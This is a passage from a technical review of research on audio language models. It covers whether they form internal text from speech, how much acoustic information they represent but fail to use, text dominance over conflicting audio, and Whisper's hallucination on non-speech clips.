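For Qwen2-Audio, the probe recovers half the characters at layer 0, while the lens finds almost no words there. Both results can be right, because the letters may lie in directions that a trained classifier can find but the output matrix doesn't use.

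Billa attributes the contrast between the models to their architecture, calling Qwen2-Audio a cross-attention model. In such a model, the audio vectors stay outside the language model's sequence, and extra layers pass information from them to the text positions. The Qwen2-Audio report by Chu and colleagues mentions no such layers and describes the same design as Qwen-Audio's, with a language model conditioned on the encoder's output. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) also edited Qwen2-Audio's activity at the positions of its audio vectors, and a cross-attention model would have no such positions. Billa's measurements are still valid, but the differences between the two models more likely come from their training.

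A second problem is that the matched-backbone test didn't hold the language model fixed for Qwen2-Audio. The Qwen2-Audio report names Qwen-7B as the language model, but Billa built the matched cascade from Qwen2-7B. Qwen2-Audio has a layer 31, which also points to the older model because Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers. Some of Qwen2-Audio's low agreement with its cascade (a kappa of 0.54 on sentiment) may therefore come from comparing two different language models.

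### Feeding the decoded text to a second model

To test whether Ultravox works from the words that the lens finds, Billa gave the text decoded at layer 31, with the same question, to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, Ultravox's backbone. The agreement columns show Cohen's kappa between Ultravox's answers and Llama's answers from each kind of text.

| Task | Agreement, decoded text | Agreement, Whisper transcript | Accuracy from decoded text | Ultravox's accuracy |
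|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.94 | 0.93 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.74 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense | 0.25 | 0.80 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.15 | 0.56 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

A few surviving keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to sort news by topic. Sentiment can depend on a single "not", and on that task the second copy did no better than chance, while Ultravox scored 84.2% on the same recordings. Ultravox must have represented the meaning of those sentences in some form that the lens doesn't show at layer 31.

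Even for news topics, the fact that the decoded text reproduces Ultravox's answers doesn't show that the text causes them, contrary to Billa's reasoning. Whisper's transcript reproduces those answers almost as well, although Ultravox never receives it. Two accounts of the same news story will usually lead the same language model to the same topic.

Another difficulty is how late the words appear. The answer can draw on an audio position only through attention, which at each layer uses what earlier layers have produced. A word that first appears at layer 31 of a 32-layer model therefore has at most one layer left in which to influence the answer. Whatever Ultravox uses to answer must form earlier, where the lens recovers far fewer words.

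### Why zero is the wrong score

The erasure experiment was meant to show that the text is necessary. Billa fitted LEACE to the first word of each recording, 159 labels in all, and removed the corresponding directions at all nine layers. Other erasers targeted the individual characters, the overall frequency of each character, or 159 random directions.

| What was erased | Ultravox, topic | Ultravox, sentiment | Ultravox, commonsense | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment |
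|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 83.0% |
| First-word directions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Character directions | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% | 0.0% |
| Character-frequency directions | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| Random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 79.5% |
| Chance level | 25% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Billa concludes that both models need their internal text. But the sentiment task has 1,000 recordings and two possible labels, so a model that had lost all trace of the words and still gave one of the labels would be right about 500 times. To be wrong every time, it would have to identify the correct label and always give the other one. It is far more likely that the edited models no longer produced either label, so the scoring program marked every answer wrong.

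The method makes this quite likely. Billa fitted the erasers on vectors from audio, but they ran on every pass through the model, including those in which it wrote its answer, so they also altered the vectors for written words. The average $\mu$ of the audio vectors was so wrong for written tokens that including it made the model collapse, so Billa switched that term off. Without it, the first number in the two-number example becomes 0 instead of 2, and later layers may never have received a 0 there.

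*LEACE* measured how much erasure can damage ordinary text models. It removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) at every layer and scored the models' text prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.69 intact and 1.73 after LEACE. An older eraser, which lacks the averaging term and ignores correlations between features, raised the score to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequency alone. Even with LEACE, some Pythia models did worse than word-frequency guessing.

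Random erasure did little harm in both studies, so removing just any 159 directions doesn't break a model. But the backbone may still need the first-word directions to read a question and write a reply. Ultravox's topic score is also odd. With the character directions erased, it fell to 9%, well below chance, while the commonsense score stayed at more than twice chance. Identifying a news topic takes the fewest words, so losing a transcript should have hurt the topic score least.

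A better control would apply the same erasers to the backbone while it reads a typed question. If the model also scored zero then, the collapse would not be evidence of anything specific to sound. The experiment as it stands supports a weaker claim, that these models can't answer without the directions in which they represent words.

### Swapping parts between spoken and written input

Cho and colleagues used a gentler edit on the same two models. They gave each model a spoken statement and a written one that contradicted it, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" in the audio and "Open stations" in the text, and asked which was right. They identified the attention heads and neurons that mattered most for each kind of input, then replaced their activity with its average, either only at the audio positions or only at the text positions. They scored only the two permitted answers,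 so a garbled reply couldn't be counted as a wrong answer.

With the parts that handle speech averaged out, Ultravox chose the spoken version of swapped adjectives 4% of the time, down from 37%, and Qwen2-Audio 13%, down from 33%. On negations, Qwen2-Audio's rate didn't fall (40% before, 45% after). So these parts mostly carry spoken words to the answer.

If a model turned speech into the equivalent of typed words early on, the same parts of the model should handle both speech and text. In Qwen2-Audio, the parts used for speech and those used for text barely overlap at the positions of the statement, with a score of about 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the sets are identical. Ultravox scores above 0.40. Exchanging the two sets at those positions reduced performance almost to guessing. At the positions of the question and the answer, the overlap was much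 higher in both models, and exchanging the sets made little difference.

Spoken and written statements therefore go through different parts of the model and reach a common form later. Ultravox shares more of its processing between speech and text, which fits its closer agreement with its cascade. When Cho and colleagues copied the audio vectors from late layers back into earlier ones, Qwen2-Audio followed the audio 46% of the time instead of 30%. One reading is that speech normally reaches its text-like form too late to compete with writing.

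### Words that no one trained the model to write

Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio might represent speech as text internally simply because their builders trained them with transcripts or text replies. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models without that training. These models treat speech as discrete tokens and learn only to predict the next token in sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence (for example, "the monkey climbed" in text, then the next words in speech tokens). They are never trained to transcribe speech.

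In a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, the lens still ranked the spoken word among its ten most probable tokens for about 62% of words. A second method, which compares each vector with the model's own vectors for written words, found 69%, and a linear probe found over 80%. The criterion is generous, since a word counts as found if it shows up at any layer, at any moment while the speaker says it. But unspoken words of similar frequency scored far lower, a check that Billa's word count lacks. On 2,100 natural recordings, the lens found 72% of words.

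The effect depended on how the model was trained. A model that started from a trained text model and saw mixed sequences reached 49%. One that started from a text model but saw no mixed sequences reached 4%, and one that saw mixed sequences but had no earlier text training reached 2%. So the vocabulary comes from the text model, and training on mixed sequences teaches the model to connect that vocabulary to sound.

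This inner text can be incomplete or wrong. "Pakistan" first appears as "pack", and "lime" sometimes ends up as "line". It can also include words the speaker hasn't said yet. After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens shows "London". Sternberg and colleagues found that models with more readable words also answered factual questions better (a rank correlation of 0.70 across models), but they didn't test whether the words cause the answers. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), four speech models all scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing, so whatever forms inside them is a poorer input than written text.

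In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to the 48-layer backbone of Qwen3-Omni. The recording comes before the question in the input, so nothing at the audio positions can depend on the printed options. In the middle layers, a roar produced "lion". A roar has no words, so "lion" is a label for the sound, not a transcript.

Although all the clips and questions were in English, 38.5% of the top readings were Chinese words and 52.6% were English. The readings for a single clip included the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Chinese word for music was the top reading on 30% of music clips and only 6% of others, so it isn't just a token that appears often regardless of the audio. A transcript of English speech would be in English, so these layers seem to hold something closer to the concept, which the lens shows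 as the nearest word.

The most striking case is a clip about President Nixon. When asked to transcribe it, Qwen3-Omni produced a few garbled characters, but the lens showed "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, then "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". Fan and colleagues read this as a chain of inference. They concede that the words may have been spoken, and "water" next to "gate" is what an internal transcript of "Watergate" would look like. It is also one hand-picked clip. Across 140 clips, the sound did shape the lens readings, though not strongly. The lens picked the right option 40.0% of the time with the real recording, 32.2% with a different clip of the same kind and 21.8% with silence.

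They also tested whether the model uses this content. They took ten clips that the model had answered correctly, blanked the audio, and copied the original hidden states back in at the audio positions. Restoring the early layers recovered all ten answers, restoring the middle layers recovered nine, and restoring the last fifth recovered none. By that depth the answer no longer drew on the audio positions, which is another reason to doubt that the words at Ultravox's layer 31 affect its answers.

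### How the sound reaches the answer

Causal tracing uses the same copying to find where sound and text meet. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, ran a model on a recording and then on silence. They copied the hidden states of the question's words, one layer at a time, from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

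$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silence}}}{P_{\text{recording}} - P_{\text{silence}}}$$

If the answer "dog" has a probability of 0.8 with the recording, 0.2 with silence and 0.65 after copying, the recovery is 0.75.

In the DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio it stayed near zero until somewhere between layers 18 and 31, and in Voxtral it came early. In all of them, the last word before the answer carried the most information. The questions concerned animals, emotion, gender and language, so the results are limited evidence of how spoken words pass through the models. Silence is also a less neutral substitute than Chen and colleagues suppose, since it can change a model's answers by itself. Still, a language model given a finished transcript would have the content from its first layer, and the Qwen models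 evidently don't work that way for these questions.

The route also depends on the task. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between chosen groups of positions, five layers at a time, in four models that included Qwen3-Omni. Transcription generally suffered most when the output words could not attend to the audio. That link mattered less for multiple-choice questions about sound, where audio information first moved into the positions of the question and the answer then drew on those. Because blocking one link makes a model redistribute its attention over the others, the method can show which route matters more, but not that a model uses only that route.

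Zhang and colleagues also joined pairs of recordings end to end, which gives a more direct test of the internal-transcript idea. Transcription barely worsened, with word error rates rising by at most 1.3 points and staying below 4.5%. They then joined two one-word spoken commands and asked which words occurred, in what order or in which half.

| Model | One command | Two joined commands |
|---|---|---|
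| Audio Flamingo Next | 96.7% | 43.7% |
| MiMo-Audio | 94.7% | 40.7% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 97.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 88.7% |

A two-word transcript would be enough to answer each of these questions. Three of the models can accurately transcribe joined sentences but still failed about half the time or more, so they don't seem to use anything like the transcript they could have written. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues tested transcription on read sentences, not on the joined commands.

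### Which meaning of "without intermediate text" survives

In every model that researchers have examined closely, something like text forms between the sound and the answer. The phrase "without intermediate text" still accurately describes how the model's parts connect, and any answer the model gives without first writing a transcript.

The opposite claim, that these models work internally as cascades, also goes beyond the evidence. The words that form inside them are incomplete, sometimes wrong, sometimes in another language, and sometimes the name of a noise. They are more like notes than a transcript, and nobody has yet shown that the answers depend on them. A test that erased these words only at the audio positions in the middle layers, scored only the permitted answers, and repeated the erasure on typed input as a control would come much closer to settling the question.

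## Acoustic information the models hold but do not use

A model can miss the bitterness in "Great, the train is late" for several reasons. The encoder may never have represented the tone, or the projector or a later layer may have blurred it. The tone may also have reached the layers that determine the answer, but those layers based the answer on the words. The reply is equally wrong in each case, but the model needs a different encoder if its encoder never captures the tone, whereas more training may be enough if it holds the tone without using it.

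Kang and colleagues' encoder seemed to lose some information about a speaker's style before its output, while Jin and colleagues' system failed to use information about a speaker's gender that its vectors still contained. Researchers need to test many models on many kinds of question to find out how common each problem is.

### What the original recording adds

*Beyond the Transcript*, by Peng and colleagues, sorts 92 tasks from six benchmarks by the information needed to answer them. The 36 lexical tasks, such as working out a speaker's intention, depend on the words. The 30 global-attribute tasks concern a property of the whole recording, such as the speaker's gender or emotion, or the background scene. The 12 structure tasks concern something within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed or which of two segments has the higher pitch. The other 14 tasks mix these kinds,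 and the paper leaves them out of its averages.

They gave 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13,707 questions with five different inputs: the question alone, a Whisper transcript, a synthetic voice reading that transcript, the original recording, and the transcript together with the recording. From these they calculated the recording gain, the accuracy that a model gains from the original recording over inputs that keep only its words. They measured it in two ways:

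$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{recording}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{synthetic reading}}$$

$$H = \text{accuracy}_{\text{transcript and recording}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{transcript}}$$

A synthetic reading of the traveller's remark keeps the words but loses the bitterness, the traveller's voice and the barking dog. If a model identifies the traveller's mood equally often from the synthetic reading and the original recording, its $S$ is zero. The researchers used one female and one male synthetic voice for each transcript, so a model that judges the speaker's gender from the synthetic voice is right half the time.

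$S$ includes any effect of synthetic speech being easier or harder to process than natural speech, and $H$ includes any effect of giving the model text and sound together. These effects are different, so a result that appears in both $S$ and $H$ is more convincing. But both measures rely on the same Whisper transcript, so a transcription error can count as a gain from the recording.

Unlike acoustic surplus, which assumes an ideal listener, the recording gain measures what a particular model gets out of the sound.

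| Kind of task | Open models, accuracy | S | H | Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 76.9% | about 0 | about 0 | 90.2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Whole recording | 46.7% | 9.8 | 8.0 | 75.3% | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Structure | 33.5% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Gemini's results show that the recordings contain usable cues, but the open models gained only about three points from the original recording on structure tasks. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest open model, reached only 49.8%, with gains of 12.0 and 10.1 points.

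Better use of the recording explains only part of Gemini's lead. The difference in $S$ accounts for 23.3 points of its 41.9-point lead on structure tasks. Subtracting $S$ from accuracy gives the score on synthetic readings, which is 49.0% for Gemini and 30.4% for the open models. The original voice can't explain that difference. Some structure questions probably leave clues in the words that a stronger language model can exploit. Peng and colleagues dropped one stress test for this reason, after Gemini correctly answered 92.5% of a sample of 40 items from the transcript alone.

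### Pitch that a probe can read

To find out whether the weaker models lack the information or fail to use it, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For the pitch test, they joined two utterances by the same speaker, raising the pitch of one and lowering the pitch of the other. They averaged the model's vectors over each utterance, and the probe predicted which utterance was higher from the difference between the two averages.

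At layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B, the probe was right 97.9% of the time. The model's answers to the same questions were right 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe reached 88.0% at layer 2, and the model answered 54.3% correctly. The researchers call the difference between probe accuracy and answer accuracy the utilization gap. On every task they probed, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers.

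Some cues fade between the early layers and the last. In Gemma-4 12B, probes for gender, accent, emotion, scene, pitch and the stressed word all became less accurate across layers 10 to 25. That is roughly where Harwath and colleagues found that the layers stop working as an encoder and start combining the sound with the question. But in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe at the last layer identified the word a speaker had drawn out with 96.2% accuracy, while the model answered only 37.1% of questions about that word correctly (chance was 25%). Fading therefore can't be the only reason models fail to use acoustic cues.

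The comparison favours the probes. They were trained on labelled examples for the exact task, and on structure questions they also received the boundaries of each segment. The model had to work out from a written question what to compare and where. The full 48-point gap on pitch therefore doesn't measure how much the model could have improved without further training. The probe results also don't show whether the later layers fail to use usable pitch information or receive it in a form they can't use. But they do show that pitch information reached the backbone.

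### Repairing the middle layers

Peng and colleagues then trained low-rank adapters in the layers where the probes' accuracy declined (10–25 of Gemma-4 12B and 2–11 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B). The training set had 103,878 questions on 219 hours of audio, mostly audiobooks. The researchers knew many of the answers because they had altered the pitch or length of a word themselves.

Training only on such questions would have damaged the models' understanding of words. The researchers therefore added 16,000 questions about content and trained with the penalty

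$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 16 \times \text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where KL measures how far the adapted model's probabilities $p_\theta$ have moved from the original model's $p_{\text{base}}$ on the content questions. Without this term, accuracy on lexical tasks fell by 10.5 points in Gemma-4 12B and 5.6 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Model | Lexical, before and after | Whole recording, before and after | Structure, before and after |
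|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 78.3%, 79.1% | 34.7%, 53.6% | 35.4%, 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 83.4%, 83.7% | 56.7%, 69.5% | 34.0%, 78.4% |

The repaired Qwen2.5-Omni-7B narrowly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on structure tasks. But in 34 of the 42 attribute and structure tasks, its training questions used the same templates, numbers of options and label words as the test questions, so it had been trained on the test's format.

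Learning the format can't account for most of the improvement, though, because it should also have helped with synthetic readings. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score on structure tasks rose by only about 7 points on those readings, compared with 44 on the original recordings. The recording gain $S$ rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points, so the model was using much more information from the voice.

Peng and colleagues also switched the adapter on only at the positions of the audio vectors or only at the text positions. If the model had mainly learned how to read the question, the text positions should have mattered most. In Gemma-4 12B, the audio positions alone recovered 57% of the improvement on structure tasks and the text positions 33%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, each set of positions recovered about a third, and the rest required both. In the headline result, it is therefore hardest to separate learning to handle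 the questions from learning to use the sound.

Results were mixed on tasks the models had not been trained on. On the benchmark's loudness comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 25.7% to 58.4%, but Gemma-4 12B rose only from 17.8% to 23.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On seven untrained tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, Gemma-4 12B lost 4.1 points on average and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained 4.3. Both models also got about 15 points worse at counting the turns in a dialogue. The repair shows that a small change can help models use information they already hold, but it did not teach them to use sound in general.

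### Intonation and emotion in the last layers

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tried to determine where individual cues fail. They used sentences whose words stay the same while the voice changes, so that "The train is late" could be a statement or a question. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal.

Probes on the projector's output could recover intonation in all four models and emotion in the three with Whisper-style encoders. In Phi-4-Multimodal, however, probes recovered emotion from one set of recordings no better with the trained encoder than with one that had random weights. Training only the language model further is unlikely to fix this.

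The researchers then used the logit lens to look for the right answer in the later layers, and compared the model's actual answers in three conditions. It received the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a written statement of how the speaker sounded. The share recovered is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with written cue} - \text{transcript}}$$

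If a model identifies 40% of angry remarks from transcripts alone, 80% when told that the speaker sounds angry, and 50% from the recordings, its recovery is 25%, because the recordings add 10 points and being told adds 40. On intonation, three of the models recovered between 30% and 36%. DeSTA2.5-Audio recovered nothing and called every clip a statement, even though its late hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly.

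Such a result is possible because separating two groups only requires their scores to differ. Suppose a model gives "question" a probability of 20% for every rising sentence and 5% for every falling one. These probabilities would separate the sentences perfectly, but the model would always answer "statement". DeSTA2.5-Audio may therefore have such a strong bias toward one answer that intonation changes the probabilities but never the answer.

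Peng and Nuchged judged that models underused a cue they represented in seven of 11 combinations of model and test. The written cue is a demanding standard because it practically states the answer, while a voice only suggests it, so even an attentive listener would probably recover less than 100%. The case for underuse is strong for DeSTA2.5-Audio on intonation and weaker where a model recovered around half.

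They also tested whether the late hidden states influence the answer. For each pair of categories, such as angry and neutral speech, they took the difference between the two average states and added a multiple of it to the state from which the model begins its answer. This moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 cases. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had recognised 37% of the angry clips in one test, and adding a large enough multiple raised that to 100%. But large multiples also made the models misclassify clips from the opposite category. This part of the hidden state can therefore determine the answer, though changing it mostly made the model favour one label and did not help it judge the recording.

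### Emotion in the words and in the voice

The LISTEN test, from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), separates the emotion in a speaker's words from the emotion in the voice. Its 7,939 questions cover four situations: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that agree, words and voice that conflict, and wordless sounds such as laughter or sighs. Most of the conflicting clips are sarcastic remarks from television.

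The table gives accuracy from the recording alone. The second column is the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

| Situation | Most common emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 26.5% | 36.6% | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
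| Laughter, sighs and similar | 32.6% | 22.7% | 21.0% | 15.7% |

When the words were neutral, the models got some information from the voice, scoring about twice as high as they would by always giving the same answer. They did no better than that baseline on conflicting clips and worse on wordless sounds. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses knowledge of the test's labels, which the models lack. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated what each model would score if it gave its own mix of answers at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 22.5% on the conflicting clips that way, so its actual 36.9% still reflects some sensitivity to the recordings.

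Chen and colleagues conclude that these models largely transcribe. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the neutral sentences from text alone and 34.9% from audio, but this gap is misleading as support for their conclusion because the correct answer to every text-only question was "neutral". When the researchers added the transcript to the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8% even though the model had lost no information, which is a better sign of reliance on words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 41.7%.

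In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), every model performed at chance when a speaker in pain read a neutral sentence, and nearly perfectly when the speaker put the pain into words. Giving the models 20 examples did not help. This test alone can't show whether the models' vectors lacked information about the pain or contained it and the models did not use it.

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, a harder test with 2,000 generated clips in which the words contradict the sound. For example, an elderly voice claims to be a child, or several voices say that only one person is speaking. Across 12 models, 15.3% of answers matched the voice and 64.3% matched the false claim. GPT-4o Audio matched the voice 8.6% of the time.

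It is reasonable for a model to rely on a speaker's stated age, since few people use a synthetic voice to lie about their age. These scores therefore exaggerate how often models would be wrong in ordinary use. Still, the questions are about the sound, and a person with normal hearing would notice that the voice contradicts the claim.

Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps the pitch, loudness and quality of the voice. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 38.8%, and GPT-4o Audio's from 8.6% to 43.9%. The models could therefore use part of the acoustic information once the misleading words were gone.

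Probes showed that Audio Flamingo 3 also loses information. Comparisons of pitch, loudness and speed were easier to recover from the early or middle layers of its encoder than from the last one, and recovery often dropped again at the projector. The researchers therefore passed several encoder layers to the language model, mixing them according to the question:

$$\tilde{Z} = \sum_l \alpha_l\, Z^{(l)}$$

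Here $Z^{(l)}$ is the projected output of encoder layer $l$, and a small text network sets the weights $\alpha_l$ after processing the question. It can give the middle layers more weight for a question about pitch. The audio features that reach the backbone therefore depend partly on the question, unlike in Qwen-Audio.

With similar fine-tuning but no mixing, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 34.8% on VoxParadox. Mixing raised that to 60.0%, and a final stage of preference training raised it to 65.2%. Qwen2-Audio rose from 14.9% to a final 72.3%. The gain from mixing suggests that much of the failure on these tasks occurred because the standard connection never delivered the necessary information. Qwen2-Audio also improved beyond contradictory clips, rising from 34.4% to 63.3% on MMSU's questions about paralinguistic cues.

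### Written claims that contradict the sound

Text in the prompt can also conflict with the audio. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about recordings fell from 87.5% to 1.5% when the prompt contained a false description of the audio. But the prompt presented the description as derived from the audio, so the model had a reason to trust it.

Billa's *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) compares conflicts between a recording and a text with conflicts between two texts. Gemini followed a false text 16.6% of the time when the correct information was in a recording, but only 1.6% when it was in another text. For GPT-4o the figures were 23.2% and 0.9%. The models could evidently choose the right source when both were written, so they gave less weight to the same information when it was spoken. Cho and colleagues tested eight languages, using natural voices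 and freely written answers, and found a preference for text in most of them.

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text that contradicts the speaker's voice, such as a written claim that the speaker is male paired with a female voice. Six models followed the written claim in 78% of cases on average. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the middle of the encoder through to the projector's output, so the failure occurred later in the model.

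The researchers then stopped parts of Qwen2-Audio from attending to the false claim. Blocking the position that produces the answer to a multiple-choice question changed almost nothing, because the words of the question and options in between already contained information from the claim. When the model described the speaker in its own words, the researchers blocked each new token from attending to the claim in layers 10 to 21. The share of descriptions that repeated the false gender fell from 100% to 43% (95% range 27% to 61%). Accuracy on clips where the claim was true did not fall.

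This traces the failure to information from the text spreading from one position to the next, at least in one model with acted recordings. It is a crude remedy because it weakens the written claim even when the claim is true. If the recording is noisy and the user correctly says who is speaking, the model should use that information.

*Beyond Text Following* (2026) describes a more selective correction. In many conflicts between the recording and the text, the model favours the right answer when given the recording alone but switches to the text's answer when given both. The correction blends the answer scores from these two conditions, but only for cues that the model can already identify from the audio.

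Models sometimes follow the audio when the text conflicts with it. In *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (2025), a model answered according to the emotion in the recording in 17 of 27 cases where the question implied the opposite emotion. The sample is small (95% confidence interval about 42% to 81%), but even the low end is far from complete reliance on text.

### Steering with attention heads

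An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier positions. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) measured the share of attention that each of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 heads gave to the audio from the last position in the prompt, and correlated that share with whether the model answered correctly. They called the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, audio specialists.

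The model then runs twice on each question, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. The researchers add the difference to the model's final state:

$$h^* = h_{\text{final}} + \beta \sum_{l} w_l \left(h_l^{\text{audio}} - h_l^{\text{silence}}\right)$$

The sum covers the layers that contain specialist heads, $w_l$ is the share of the specialists in layer $l$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. If silence makes the model lean towards "cow" and the recording shifts it a little towards "dog", the formula enlarges that shift.

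On MMAU's 1,000-question set, accuracy rose from 49.20% to 57.25% for Qwen2-Audio and from 64.50% to 69.40% for R1-AQA, a related model trained further by reinforcement learning. Applying the same method to randomly chosen heads added about two points in each model, so selecting specialist heads accounts for roughly six points of the gain in Qwen2-Audio and three in R1-AQA.

The method amplifies any effect the recording has, including a misleading one, and a large $\beta$ lowered accuracy. It also doubles the computation. Qwen2-Audio improved most on speech questions, where many answers depend on words, so better use of the recording does not necessarily mean better use of tone. Still, the results show that some of the model's errors came from giving too little weight to evidence it already had.

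### Whether written reasoning helps

Many language models answer better after writing out their reasoning. Audio models might also benefit from describing the pitch and pace of a voice before drawing a conclusion. According to *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), the first study of this technique in audio found that it helped on easy and medium questions but sometimes confused models on harder ones.

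*Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, attributes models' neglect of acoustic information to "textual surrogate reasoning". A model asked why a song is melancholy might cite sad lyrics instead of the minor key and falling melody, because it learned to reason from examples written for text models. To correct this, StepFun generated several chains of reasoning for each question about sound, kept those that mentioned acoustic features and reached the right answer, and trained the model on them, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 0.8 points and the presence of written reasoning earned 0.2. Without those 0.2 points, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500.

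| Test | Step-Audio 2 | Step-Audio-R1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio, spoken logic problems | 59.1% | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| Spoken-MQA, spoken mathematics | 88.8% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| MMSU, speech | 64.3% | 75.9% | 82.9% |
| MMAU, speech, sounds and music | 78.0% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| Wild Speech, conversation | 51.1% | 70.6% | 76.4% |

Reasoning evidently helps with spoken problems, and Step-Audio-R1's average was 15 points above its predecessor's. Half of that gain comes from the logic problems, which a text model could solve from a good transcript. The score did not improve on MMAU, the only one of the five benchmarks that includes environmental sound and music. The training filter can also pass a chain of reasoning that mentions a falling melody because sad songs often have one, even if the model never used the melody to reach its answer.

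VoxParadox tests this more directly. Of the 12 models, Step-Audio-R1 scored highest on MMSU's paralinguistic questions, at 54.5%, but it scored 17.5% on VoxParadox. There it was right 93% of the time when counting speakers but averaged only 9% across the other nine tasks. Its reasoning didn't keep it from relying on what the speakers said about themselves.

The model's successor still gets its sound from the same source. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen encoder whose output the model halves in length before it starts reasoning. Longer reasoning can't recover an acoustic cue lost in these steps, though it can make better use of one that remains.

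Transcribing a recording before answering can also strengthen a model's bias towards words. In Billa's conflict tests, models followed the false text more often when made to transcribe first, and less often when told to trust that text less. The transcript becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, and it contains none of the speaker's tone.

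## Reliability on silence, environmental sound and music

If a smoke alarm goes off while nobody is talking, a perfect transcript of the recording is empty, so a cascade that passes only the transcript to its language model leaves the model with no information about the alarm. Non-speech sound is therefore the clearest reason to give a language model the recording itself.

The builder of a cascade can add a caption of the sounds, as *DeSTA2.5-Audio* did. *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) compared four early audio-native models with a cascade that joined a captioning program and Whisper to ChatGPT. The researchers tested them on questions such as whether a clip contains the sound of a dog. When the researchers picked the absent sounds for the questions at random, the cascade answered 79.8% of the questions correctly, and the best audio-native model,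 SALMONN-13B, answered 67.6% correctly.

The two designs made opposite errors. Half the questions named a sound that was in the clip, so the rates of missed sounds and false reports can be calculated from the published figures. The cascade rejected 97.6% of the absent sounds but recognised only about 62% of the present ones, probably because captions mention only the main sounds. Qwen-Audio's chat version recognised nearly all the present sounds but also reported about 70% of the absent ones. A user who needs to know about a smoke alarm might well prefer false reports to missed ones, so the cascade's higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make it the better design for that job.

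### Recognisers that write words over silence

A cascade also depends on its recogniser to write nothing when nobody speaks, and Whisper is bad at this. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran several versions of it on 1,810 clips without speech. These are the results for Whisper-large-v3:

| Clips | Number | Wrote words | Wrote anything, even a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
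| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other non-speech sound | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

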